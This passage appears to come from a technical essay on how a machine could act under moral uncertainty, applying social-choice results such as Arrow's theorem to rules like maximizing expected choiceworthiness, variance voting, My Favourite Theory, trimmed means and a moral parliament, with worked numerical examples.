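Moore and colleagues tested which rule people prefer. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and to choose the best compromise. In one scenario, a proposal saves the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per medical visit, and another saves each group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201, which makes it the Nash answer. In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the text chose the Nash answer in 116 of 216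 responses and the answer with the largest sum in 37. The preference for the Nash answer was stronger, at 165 responses to 26, when participants also saw a bar chart designed to favour the sum, with areas that represented the sums.

Participants who saw only text were often confused. When both rules recommended the same proposal, these participants chose it in just 56 of 132 responses, where guessing would have produced 44. The results with charts are more reliable and show a clear preference for the product. But the two rules seldom give different answers. Moore and colleagues also applied them to a large collection of moral dilemmas in which different values support or oppose an action, and the rules differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases.

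The survey was about groups of people, and Moore and colleagues caution that the assumptions may not apply to a single agent who is unsure between moral theories. When a proposal gives one group a dollar and the others 101, the people in that group are deprived. A moral theory cannot be deprived of anything. Its low score matters only if the theory is true, because then the agent has done something seriously wrong. Someone who thinks that avoiding serious wrongs deserves extra weight has a reason to multiply the scores. MacAskill and colleagues add them because they see no reason to be more cautious about moral risks than about other risks, a question the survey did not cover.

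## What Arrow's theorem rules out at any level of computing power

When the theories only rank the options, an obvious way to combine them is to compare the options two at a time and, in each pair, favor the one ranked higher by theories with more total credence. MacAskill and colleagues show with an example that this can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Jason must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is a recent graduate with a strong CV and a privileged background, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason has a credence of 0.3 in a form of virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in a non-consequentialist view that goes by qualifications and ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B.

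A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, and C beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, so every applicant loses to another one. If Jason's program compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the job. C gets it if the program starts with A and B, A gets it if the program starts with B and C, and B gets it if the program starts with A and C.

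The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't limited to majority voting.

### The theorem, with theories as voters

Arrow studied how to combine people's preferences. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) spells out how to translate this to moral uncertainty, with moral theories' rankings of options in place of people's preferences and credences as the weights. Arrow's framework has no weights, but his theorem still applies because, once the credences are fixed, any rule for combining the rankings is a procedure of the kind he studied. The theorem therefore holds for each assignment of credences separately.

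The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which for moral theories become:

- The rule gives an answer for every combination of rankings the theories could supply.
- The answer is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Complete means that it compares every pair of options. Transitive means that if A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
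- Pareto: if every theory ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the overall ranking of A and B depends only on how the theories rank A and B.
- No theory is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows, whatever the other theories say.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the same result as the claim that only dictatorships satisfy both Pareto and IIA. With two options, choosing the one whose supporting theories have more total credence meets every condition unless one theory has more than half the credence.

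Computing power makes no difference because Arrow's theorem concerns which answers a rule gives, regardless of how it computes them. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so three theories can produce 13³, or 2,197, combinations of rankings. A rule assigns one of the 13 rankings to each combination. The number of possible rules has more than 2,400 digits, and every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions.

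### Why the conditions collide

A standard proof uses decisive groups of theories. A group is decisive if the overall ranking puts one option above another whenever every theory in the group does, however the other theories rank the two. The Pareto condition makes the group of all theories decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive theory, which is a dictator.

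A group of theories is decisive if the overall ranking follows it on even one pair of options that every other theory ranks the opposite way. Suppose the overall ranking puts A above B when the group does and every other theory ranks B above A. By IIA, it does so whenever the theories divide this way over A and B. Now suppose the group ranks A above B and B above C, while every other theory ranks B above both A and C. The overall ranking puts A above B, because the theories divide over that pair as before, and B above C, because all the theories agree. By transitivity, it puts A above C. This case leaves open how the other theories rank A against C, and by IIA only the theories' rankings of A and C can affect that comparison. The overall ranking therefore puts A above C whenever the group does, however the other theories rank them. Similar steps extend the result to every pair of options.

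Jason's rankings show how a decisive group shrinks. Suppose virtue theory and the non-consequentialist view are decisive together. Both rank B above C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C overall, the overall ranking agrees with virtue theory against both other theories, since only virtue theory ranks A above C. Virtue theory is therefore decisive by itself. If A is not above C overall, then B must be above A overall, because B is above C. Only the non-consequentialist view ranks B above A, so that view is decisive by itself.

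The same argument works for a larger group. We divide the group in two and give one part virtue theory's ranking, the other part the non-consequentialist ranking, and every theory outside the group the consequentialist ranking. We can do this because the rule has to handle every combination of rankings. One of the two parts must then be decisive.

Majority voting avoids dictatorship in Jason's case only by violating transitivity. The two views with a combined credence of 0.6 put B above C, and a majority of 0.7 puts C above A. Transitivity therefore requires B to be above A, but a majority of 0.7 puts A above B.

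### Fewer rankings, or a weaker result

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values because a moral criterion, unlike a person whose preferences can change, can rank a given set of options in only one way. On her view, a rule for combining moral criteria therefore doesn't need to handle rankings that those criteria never produce.

This is a good reply for a single decision. But in 1976 Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem that use only one set of rankings. These versions replace IIA with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat A and B just as it treats C and D if the theories divide over both pairs in exactly the same way. The options must also be varied enough to produce the necessary disagreements, and they probably are for a machine that makes many kinds of decision.

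The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to neutrality as a condition on people's preferences. If Peter is rich and Paul is poor, Paul favours a transfer from Peter to Paul and Peter opposes it. If Peter is poor and Paul is rich, their preferences are the same, but the transfer now takes from the poor to give to the rich. Under neutrality, the two cases must be treated alike. The objection is weaker for moral theories, because an egalitarian theory would favour the first transfer and oppose the second.

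Some machines have a narrow enough task to avoid the problem. Suppose a program decides only how much of a budget to give away, and each theory has a best amount and ranks other amounts lower the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle when preferences have this shape. The same holds when theories' votes are weighted by credence, provided that no group of theories has exactly half the total. For example, suppose the program has a credence of 0.3 in a theory that ranks giving nothing first, 0.3 in one that ranks giving half first, and 0.4 in one that ranks giving everything first. Giving half wins, because it beats giving nothing by 0.7 to 0.3 and giving everything by 0.6 to 0.4. The 0.6 includes the theory that ranks giving nothing first, since it ranks giving half above giving everything.

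Weakening the demand for a complete and transitive ranking achieves less. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, the remaining rules are oligarchies. The overall ranking follows a certain group whenever its members agree, and each member can veto a preference it opposes. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) considers a ranking that may leave some options uncompared. The voters are idealized moral advisers, and the rule must treat them alike. If the rule must also satisfy independence and Adler's Pareto conditions and allow every combination of rankings, the only possible rule is unanimity. A machine that gave its moral theories equal credence would then have no guidance wherever they disagreed.

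### Independence is not about adding options

IIA concerns changes in the theories' rankings while the menu stays the same. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD. Under the Borda rule, B's average score is 2.67 and A's is 2.33. If the theory that ranks A first moves B from second place to last, B's score drops to 2.00 and A overtakes it. Every theory still ranks A and B in the same order, so the Borda rule violates IIA.

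Menu independence requires that, if the theories' assessments stay the same, adding an option that is not chosen does not change which of the others is chosen. Ecoffet and Lehman call this condition IIA, and cite Arrow for the claim that any deterministic voting system that satisfies it along with Pareto must be a dictatorship. Arrow's own illustration makes it easy to confuse menu independence with his condition. He imagined a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. But the death changes which candidates are available while the voters' rankings stay the same. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one.

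The difference between menu independence and Arrow's IIA matters, for example, for a robot that could only ever face 50 options. Its designer computes the Borda scores of all 50 once, and the robot always takes the available option with the highest stored score, breaking ties by a fixed order. This rule satisfies Pareto and menu independence, and no theory is a dictator unless its credence exceeds 0.98. But the rule violates Arrow's IIA, because the stored order of any two options A and B depends on how the theories rank the other 48.

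Ecoffet and Lehman's claim does hold for a rule that uses only the rankings of the options on the current menu and always selects exactly one option. When A and B are the only options, the choice can depend only on how the theories rank A and B. Menu independence then makes the choices from larger menus consistent with these pairwise choices, so Arrow's conditions apply again.

IIA would be useful to a machine with limited computing power, because the program could compare two options without assessing the rest. The moral case for it is less clear. A common argument for it is that voting rules without IIA reward people for misreporting their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories can't misreport their rankings, so this argument doesn't apply here. Gerry Mackie questions whether the other options are irrelevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example,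 IIA requires the ranking of Gore and Bush to be independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot.

### Scores need a common scale

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to numerical scores and found that the impossibility remains unless the scores are comparable between individuals. The impossibility likewise applies to moral theories with interval scales but no common scale.

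For any two options considered alone, an interval scale contains no more information than a ranking. In the running example, T1 scores A at 10 and B at 9. If we multiply T1's scores by 10 and subtract 90, A has 10 and B has 0, and the new scores represent the same theory. The difference between A and B is small only in comparison with T1's scores of 0 and 1 for C and D, and IIA forbids a rule from using those scores when it ranks A and B. Arrow's theorem therefore applies again.

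Variance voting lets the scores of C and D affect the ranking of A and B. With T1's original scores of 10, 9, 0 and 1, B beats A by 0.50 to −0.08. If only T1's scores for C and D changed, to 8 and 9, A would win with 0.07 to B's 0.06. This violates IIA, but the change is reasonable. The gap between A and B grows from a tenth of the range of T1's scores to half of it, so T1's preference for A over B deserves more weight. Without a common scale, the strength of a theory's preference between two options can only be measured against its scores for the others, which makes IIA a plausible condition to give up.

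If the theories share a common scale, the difference between 10 and 9 has a definite size, so the program no longer needs that yardstick. If the raw scores in the running example were on a common scale, MEC would rank A above B by 5.0 to 4.8, whatever the scores of C and D. It would satisfy IIA because it compares A and B by their own scores, transitivity because it ranks options by a single number, and Pareto because no credence is negative. No theory could be a dictator, since any other theory with positive credence could outweigh it when the stakes were high enough.

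MEC avoids Arrow's theorem by using information the theorem excludes, including the exchange rate between different theories' scores. More computing power doesn't make it possible to calculate that rate from the scores, because they are compatible with every rate.

The shared information can be grades instead of numbers. Suppose all the theories grade options as good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and each grade means the same in every theory. The program could rank options by their median grade, the middle one when an option's grades are listed in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when there is an odd number of equally weighted voters. But if one theory's "poor" could be another's "terrible", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

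Even a common scale doesn't make every rule possible. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when people's welfare is comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional questions. For example, if two equally credible theories both score one option at 50, and score another at 100 and 0, MEC ranks the two options equally.

### Why the weights should not change between decisions

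Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, leads to weighted sums by a different route. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, an unpublished draft, apply it to moral theories. They assume that each theory ranks lotteries over a finite set of outcomes and is coherent about risk, in the sense that its ranking follows the expected value of some score. They assume the same of the machine's overall ranking. Their Pareto condition says that if every theory considers one lottery at least as good as another, so must the machine. The machine's score must then have the form

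U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where uₜ is the score under theory *t* and none of the weights c₁ to cₙ is negative.

Suppose every theory ranks two lotteries as equally good. Pareto applies in both directions, so the machine must rank them as equally good too. Its score for a lottery therefore depends only on the theories' scores for that lottery. A fifty-fifty lottery between two outcomes scores halfway between them, both for each theory and for the machine. The machine's score must then be a weighted sum of the theories' scores plus a constant, and Pareto rules out negative weights.

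The theorem doesn't determine the weights. MEC uses the credences as weights, while My Favourite Theory gives a weight of 1 to the theory with the highest credence and 0 to the others. Hänni and Popper object to rules whose choices in different decisions require different weights. They reject Nash bargaining for this reason, but both MEC and My Favourite Theory pass their test.

Variance voting has the same problem when it rescales the scores for each menu. Suppose a program considers three building projects separately, using three theories with equal credence. Rejecting a project scores 0 under every theory, and scores add up across projects.

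| Accepted project | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| Road | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| Mine | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| All three | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Each menu has two options, so variance voting follows the majority and accepts every project. But all three theories rate the combined result at −3, which is worse than rejecting every project. The three choices together therefore violate Pareto, even though each choice satisfies it separately. This is a serious fault, and it doesn't depend on any comparison between theories.

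Fixed positive weights can't produce this result. The weighted total for all three projects is negative, so at least one project must have a negative total, and the program would reject it. If the program instead averages each theory's variance over the three decisions, as Ecoffet and Lehman do over all situations, the theories have equal and constant weights and the program rejects every project. Rescaling once for a fixed set of decisions satisfies Harsanyi's theorem without a common scale. It still violates Arrow's IIA, because the weights would change if a theory scored the other options differently.

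The weights must also be the same for every option within a decision. *Accounting for Context* proves that certain ways of adjusting credences to circumstances violate Pareto when combined with a broad class of aggregation rules. Suppose one theory scores A at 10 and B at 11, while another scores A at 1 and B at 2. If a program used only the first theory to assess A and only the second to assess B, A would win by 10 to 2, even though both theories rank B higher.

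One can reject Harsanyi's conclusion by rejecting his assumptions about risk. If two equally credible theories each favour a different option, someone might prefer tossing a coin to choosing either option, because the toss gives both options a chance. A weighted sum can never rank the coin toss above both options. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't cover theories that only rank options and don't score them. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is one of these, because it violates an axiom needed to derive scores from choices between lotteries.

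### What each rule gives up

My Favourite Theory satisfies Pareto, because if every theory ranks A above B, the favourite does too. It satisfies IIA, because its ranking of A and B depends only on the favourite's assessment of those two options. If the favourite's ranking is complete and transitive, so is the result. But the favourite is a dictator. A theory with a credence of 0.24 decides everything even when four others, with 0.19 each, all disagree with it. There is a dictator whatever the credences are, though changing them can change which theory it is.

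Other rules can become dictatorships when the credence in one moral theory is high enough. The threshold is one half under pairwise majority. Under the Borda rule, it depends on the number of options and is three quarters for four options.

A program can avoid the cycles of pairwise majority by adding a step, such as the Simpson–Kramer method, which ranks each option by its worst defeat. In Jason's case it selects C, whose worst defeat is 0.6 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.3 for A and B. But the ranking of two applicants then depends on how each fares against the third, which violates IIA. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, prefers the McKelvey uncovered set, which excludes an option only if another defeats it in an especially strong sense. It would exclude none of Jason's three applicants.

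The table applies when there are at least three options and at least two theories have some credence. "Impossibility" means no rule using the same information can fix the failure without breaking another condition in the table. "Missing information" means the failure matters only when the theories lack a common scale.

| Rule | Pareto | IIA | No dictatorship | Transitive | Indifferent to each theory's units | Source of the failure |
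|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC on a common scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Missing information |
| Variance voting | Yes, within one menu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impossibility (Sen) |
| Borda rule | Yes | No | Yes, unless one credence is very high | Yes | Yes | Impossibility (Arrow) |
| Pairwise majority | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless one credence exceeds one half | No | Yes | Impossibility (Arrow) |
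| My Favourite Theory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Impossibility (Arrow) |

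## Consulting fewer moral theories

My Favourite Theory requires the least computation of any way for a machine to act under moral uncertainty, because the machine computes scores only for the theory in which it has the most credence. The method fails only one of Arrow's conditions, non-dictatorship, but it can commit the machine to an act that is wrong according to theories that together hold most of its credence.

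MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge, Julia, who is nearly certain that the defendant is innocent. A crowd outside wants him convicted. If she acquits him, the crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a court will acquit him later, when a riot will be much less likely. Julia divides her credence among three theories that only rank her options.

| Option | Utilitarian view (35%) | Common-sense view (34%) | Deontological view (31%) | Weighted Borda score |
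|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdict | First | Last | Last | 70 |
| Retrial | Second | First | Second | 134 |
| Innocent verdict | Last | Second | First | 96 |

My Favourite Theory selects whichever option is ranked highest by the theory with the most credence. In the trial case, that is the utilitarian view, with 35 per cent, so the method selects convicting an innocent man, although the other two theories, with 65 per cent between them, rank that option last. A Borda count selects a retrial instead. For each rival an option beats under a theory, it gets that theory's credence in percentage points. The retrial gets 35 from the utilitarian view, 68 (twice 34) from common sense and 31 from the deontological view, and wins easily with 134. In the running example, T1 has the most credence, so My Favourite Theory selects A, with a loss of 0.58 under variance voting.

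### How to count theories

Which theory is the favourite also depends on how the designer divides the list of theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, imagine an agent who can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist view that forbids it. She then learns that there are two slightly different forms of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, so she may not kill, even though both forms of utilitarianism require it and her total credence in them is still 0.6.

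In their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that an agent should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if she is certain she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different acts. A program with a narrow task could sometimes apply this principle. Total and average utilitarianism, for example, always agree when the number of people is fixed, so a hospital scheduler that never affects the size of the population could merge them.

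MacAskill and Ord reply that most agents would be left with tiny credences in many theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, but is unsure how much extra weight the worse off should get. She divides the 0.98 equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism that rarely disagree. Each version gets 0.01, so utilitarianism is her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

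Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that the 98 versions naturally belong together. If they do, there is a principled way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The second is that an agent should choose whatever is most likely to be right, a rule known as My Favourite Option. An example from MacAskill and Ord shows that this rule can lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves her worse off.

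| Theory | Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.33 | A, A′, C, B |
| T2 | 0.33 | C, B, A, A′ |
| T3 | 0.34 | B, A, A′, C |

An agent who starts with A will swap it for B, since two of the three theories prefer B. For the same reason, she will then swap B for C, and C for A′, which every theory ranks below A. My Favourite Theory follows T3 throughout, so it moves to B and stays there. Gustafsson and Torpman found it appealing largely because it avoids ending up with A′ and needs no common scale.

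Their version of the rule also covers ties. If the most credible theory permits several options, the machine uses the next most credible theory to choose among them, and so on down the list. This adds little computation, because the machine applies a second theory only when the first leaves a tie.

### When credences change

Gustafsson has since turned against the rule. Suppose a program has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory that gained credence and 1 on the other. If the program follows My Favourite Theory, it will take the risky option whichever theory gains.

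If the first theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it. By that theory's scores, always taking the risky option then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for always taking the safe one. By symmetry, the figures are the same if the second theory is true. The program can therefore tell in advance that its policy is worse than always taking the safe option, whichever theory is true. The calculation doesn't compare the two theories' units, so a defender of the rule can't dismiss it for assuming a common scale.

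My Favourite Theory passed Hänni and Popper's test of constant weights, but here the weight moves from one theory to another as the credences change. Other rules share the fault. With two options and two theories, variance voting, Lockhart's equal-range rule and the Borda rule all pick the option favoured by whichever theory has more credence, so they also take the risky option when they compare only the options currently available.

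Gustafsson also gives a longer version of this example in which the stakes don't depend on what the program learns, since that dependence may look suspicious. A coin toss decides which theory stands to gain from the risky option. The safe option is now worth 6 on both theories, while the risky one is worth 7 on the theory that stands to gain and 1 on the other. Following the more credible theory has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

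A machine could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that it would then have to ignore moral evidence that arrives later, and that nothing makes its starting credences more authoritative than its later ones. MEC also avoids the problem, as long as the exchange rates between theories stay fixed. Gustafsson thinks these rates are arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, because even arbitrary rates keep an agent's choices consistent. However, MEC requires computing every theory's scores, which My Favourite Theory was supposed to avoid.

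### Stopping when the remaining theories cannot matter

A program can sometimes identify the winning option without consulting every theory. Variance voting limits how far one theory can separate two options, so the program can stop once the leading option's margin is too large for the remaining theories to overturn.

After rescaling, a theory's scores over *k* options have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their squares add up to *k*. To separate two options as far as possible, a theory must give every other option a score of 0, since any other score would use up part of that total. It must also place the two options equally far from 0, at *x* and −*x*. Then 2*x*² = *k*, and the gap between them is

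2*x* = √(2*k*)

A theory with credence *c* can therefore change the difference between two options' totals by at most *c*√(2*k*). The program can stop as soon as the leading option's margin over every rival is greater than √(2*k*) times the total credence of the theories it hasn't yet evaluated.

In the running example, √(2*k*) is √8, or about 2.83. After T1, A leads B by only 0.11 and the remaining theories have half the credence, so the program has to continue. After T2, B has 0.61, A has 0.03, D has −0.27 and C has −0.38. B now leads A by 0.58, and T3, with a credence of 0.2, can change that lead by at most 0.57. The program can therefore choose B without computing T3, and the loss is certain to be zero.

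Computing the theories from highest credence to lowest shrinks the remainder fastest. But if one theory takes far more computation than the others, it may be better to leave it until last, since it may not be needed.

By the same reasoning, a program that runs out of time and chooses the current leader loses at most the combined credence of the theories it hasn't consulted multiplied by √(2*k*), where *k* is the number of options. With four options, leaving out theories with a combined credence of 0.02 can't lose more than 0.06. My Favourite Theory leaves out half the credence in the running example, so it could lose at most 1.41.

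This works best on short menus. With 1,000 options, √(2*k*) is about 44.7. If the theories computed so far spread their scores evenly, each theory's rescaled scores span only about 3.5, and the best few options are usually very close together. The program would then have to compute nearly every theory before it could stop. It also has to score the whole menu under each theory it computes, because rescaling requires the mean and standard deviation.

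Designers can tighten the limit if they know something about a theory in advance. For example, if they know that T3 always rates all but one of the four options equally, they can conclude that it separates any two options by at most 2.31, so its greatest possible effect is 0.46. But the limit is looser if the program averages each theory's variance over many decisions, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, because a theory's influence could then be concentrated in one decision. Over 100 equally frequent decisions with menus of the same size, a theory's greatest possible effect on a single decision is ten times as large.

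### Fanaticism

MEC has no such stopping point unless the scores have known limits. If one option leads by 5 points and the only remaining theory has a credence of 0.001, that theory can still reverse the result if it scores another option more than 5,000 points higher. The program can't rule this out without computing the theory's scores.

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, someone has collapsed and will die without help. The left-hand room is shut, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its four residents are inside. A utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99 scores the left-hand room at −1 and the right-hand room at −2. A deontological theory with a credence of 0.01 holds that the robot must save the person it can see, and scores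 the left-hand room at −10,000 and the right-hand room at −1,000.

After the robot computes the utilitarian theory, the left-hand room leads by 0.99 points. The deontological theory then shifts the comparison by 90 points toward the right-hand room, which wins −11.98 to −100.99. Philosophers call it fanaticism when one theory swamps another in this way.

Szabo and colleagues turn this into a property of rules. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any list of theories and any menu of options, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that replace the original theories' overall ranking with their own. MEC is *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero, because an added theory's scores can be far enough apart to outweigh all the other theories, however small its credence.

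Infinite scores make the problem worse. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Utilitarianism scores the lie 9.9 points above staying silent. But if Doug has any credence, however small, in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong, MEC forbids the lie. He should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Expected choiceworthiness is then undefined for every option, so MEC cannot rank them.

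Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem for facts should solve it for moral theories too. They also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks options, or being uncertain about the exchange rate between theories. If a lie is assumed to be equally bad under both theories, instead of a life being equally valuable, then saving ten people is worth 100 lies to the utilitarian. Lying to save them is then a net gain of 99 lies' worth under utilitarianism and a loss of one lie's worth under absolutism, so Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This solution is ingenious, but it adds more versions of the theories to consult.

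Szabo and colleagues change the rule instead. Their trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the robot trims up to 0.1, it discards the deontological scores and chooses the left-hand room. They prove that added theories can't dominate the choice if their total credence is no greater than the amount trimmed. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, which isn't fanatical for any *k* below one half. They acknowledge that the median ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence.

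More seriously, their trimmed mean can violate the Pareto principle because it discards only whole theories. In the following example, it trims up to 0.1 at each end.

| Option | Theory with credence 0.7 | Theory with credence 0.2 | Theory with credence 0.1 | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 100 | 14.1 |
| B | 0 | 59 | 58 | 17.6 |

Every theory ranks A above B, but B wins. A's highest score comes from the theory with a credence of 0.1, so the program discards that score. B's highest score comes from the theory with a credence of 0.2, which is too much to discard, so the program keeps all of B's scores. A designer can fix this by trimming exactly 0.1 of credence at each end, reducing a theory's weight where necessary. A then wins by 15.8 to 14.6.

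The median can also save computation. Once the robot has computed the utilitarian theory, which has a credence of 0.99, nothing in the deontological theory can change either median, so it can stop. Choosing the left-hand room is then an error if the full rule is MEC, with a loss of about 89 points, but not if the full rule is variance voting, which would choose the same room.

### Drawing theories at random

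A machine that can consult only one theory per decision could draw a theory at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follow that one. Over many decisions, it would follow a theory with a credence of 0.3 about 30 per cent of the time. No single theory would always determine what the machine does, the machine would not need a common scale for comparing theories, and dividing a theory into two identical versions would make no difference.

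However, the machine will never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and one scores three options 0, 99 and 100 while the other scores them 100, 99 and 0. A random draw always selects the first or third option, so its expected score is 50 on each theory, compared with 99 for the middle option. Under variance voting, the loss is 1.04 standard deviations whichever theory the machine draws.

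Repeated draws create another problem. A theory with a credence of 0.001 is unlikely to win any particular draw, but the chance that it wins at least one of 1,000 independent draws is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If that theory permits something terrible and irreversible, and the machine has the opportunity to do it in every decision, it will probably do it eventually. A single machine that drew one theory and kept it would avoid the risk from repeated draws, but in a fleet of 1,000 such machines there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one followed that theory permanently.

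Actions chosen by successive draws can also work against each other. MacAskill and Ord imagine a man divided equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one, who sabotages an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punishes himself for it on Thursday. They use this example to criticise a version of My Favourite Theory that lets an agent follow either of two tied favourites, but a machine that drew a new theory each day could behave the same way.

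Averaging several draws solves the problem of missed compromises. The machine draws *n* theories, each time with probabilities equal to the credences, and averages their rescaled scores, counting a theory twice if it comes up twice. The expected value of this average is the variance-voting total, so the machine is estimating the full rule's scores from a sample.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, shows how large the sample has to be. It applies when every draw lies within a known range. Under variance voting, a single theory's difference between two options lies between −√(2*k*) and √(2*k*). If the best option's true lead over a rival is *g*, the chance that the rival catches up in the sample is at most

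exp(−*ng*²/4*k*)

In the running example, B's true lead over A is 0.58, and 218 draws are enough to reduce A's chance to 1 per cent. B's lead over C is slightly smaller, at 0.53, so the same reduction for C takes 261 draws. These figures are conservative because the inequality allows for the worst possible pattern of scores. A normal approximation using the actual scores gives about 20 draws for A and about 50 for C.

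Sampling isn't worthwhile when there are only three theories to compute, since even 20 draws would be too many. But the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of theories, so sampling becomes worthwhile when the list is very long. A designer who is unsure how much extra weight prioritarianism should give to the worse off might represent the possibilities with 10,000 versions. With four options and a lead of 0.53, the program would still need at most 261 of them to keep a given rival's chance at 1 per cent. The designer doesn't know the lead in advance, though, and a close contest needs far more draws, because halving the lead quadruples the number.

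Sampling doesn't help with fanaticism under MEC. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply when scores are unbounded, and a sample of 261 has a 77 per cent chance of missing a theory with a credence of 0.001, even if that theory has enormous stakes. If the theory is drawn, it gets a weight of at least 1/261, nearly four times its credence.

### A parliament of theories

Random draws can also lead to compromise if representatives of the theories can make agreements before the draw. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

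Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every delegate voted for the best option by its own theory, this would be the same as drawing a theory at random. But the delegates bargain first, and the lottery gives them a reason to compromise. In the example with scores of 0, 99 and 100, suppose one theory has 90 per cent of the delegates. Without an agreement, its expected score is 90 and the other theory's is 10. If everyone votes for the middle option, both theories get 99. Under ordinary majority voting, the larger group of delegates could secure a score of 100 for its theory without compromising.

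The lottery might still select an option with hardly any support. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice this, but the designer can keep imaginary delegates unaware of it indefinitely.

Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in one that forbids pork. My Favourite Theory chooses the pie, which she would enjoy most. My Favourite Option chooses the linguine, because two views with a total credence of 0.5 permit it. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry. Only one view, with a credence of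 0.1, ranks the curry first on welfare grounds, but no delegate strongly objects to it. Their prediction is a judgment about how the bargaining would go, since the example has no numerical scores.

They also argue that a parliament finds compromises that MEC misses. Suppose theory 1 has a credence of 0.6 and theory 2 has a credence of 0.4, with their scores on a common scale.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.6) | Theory 2 (0.4) | MEC |
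|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |

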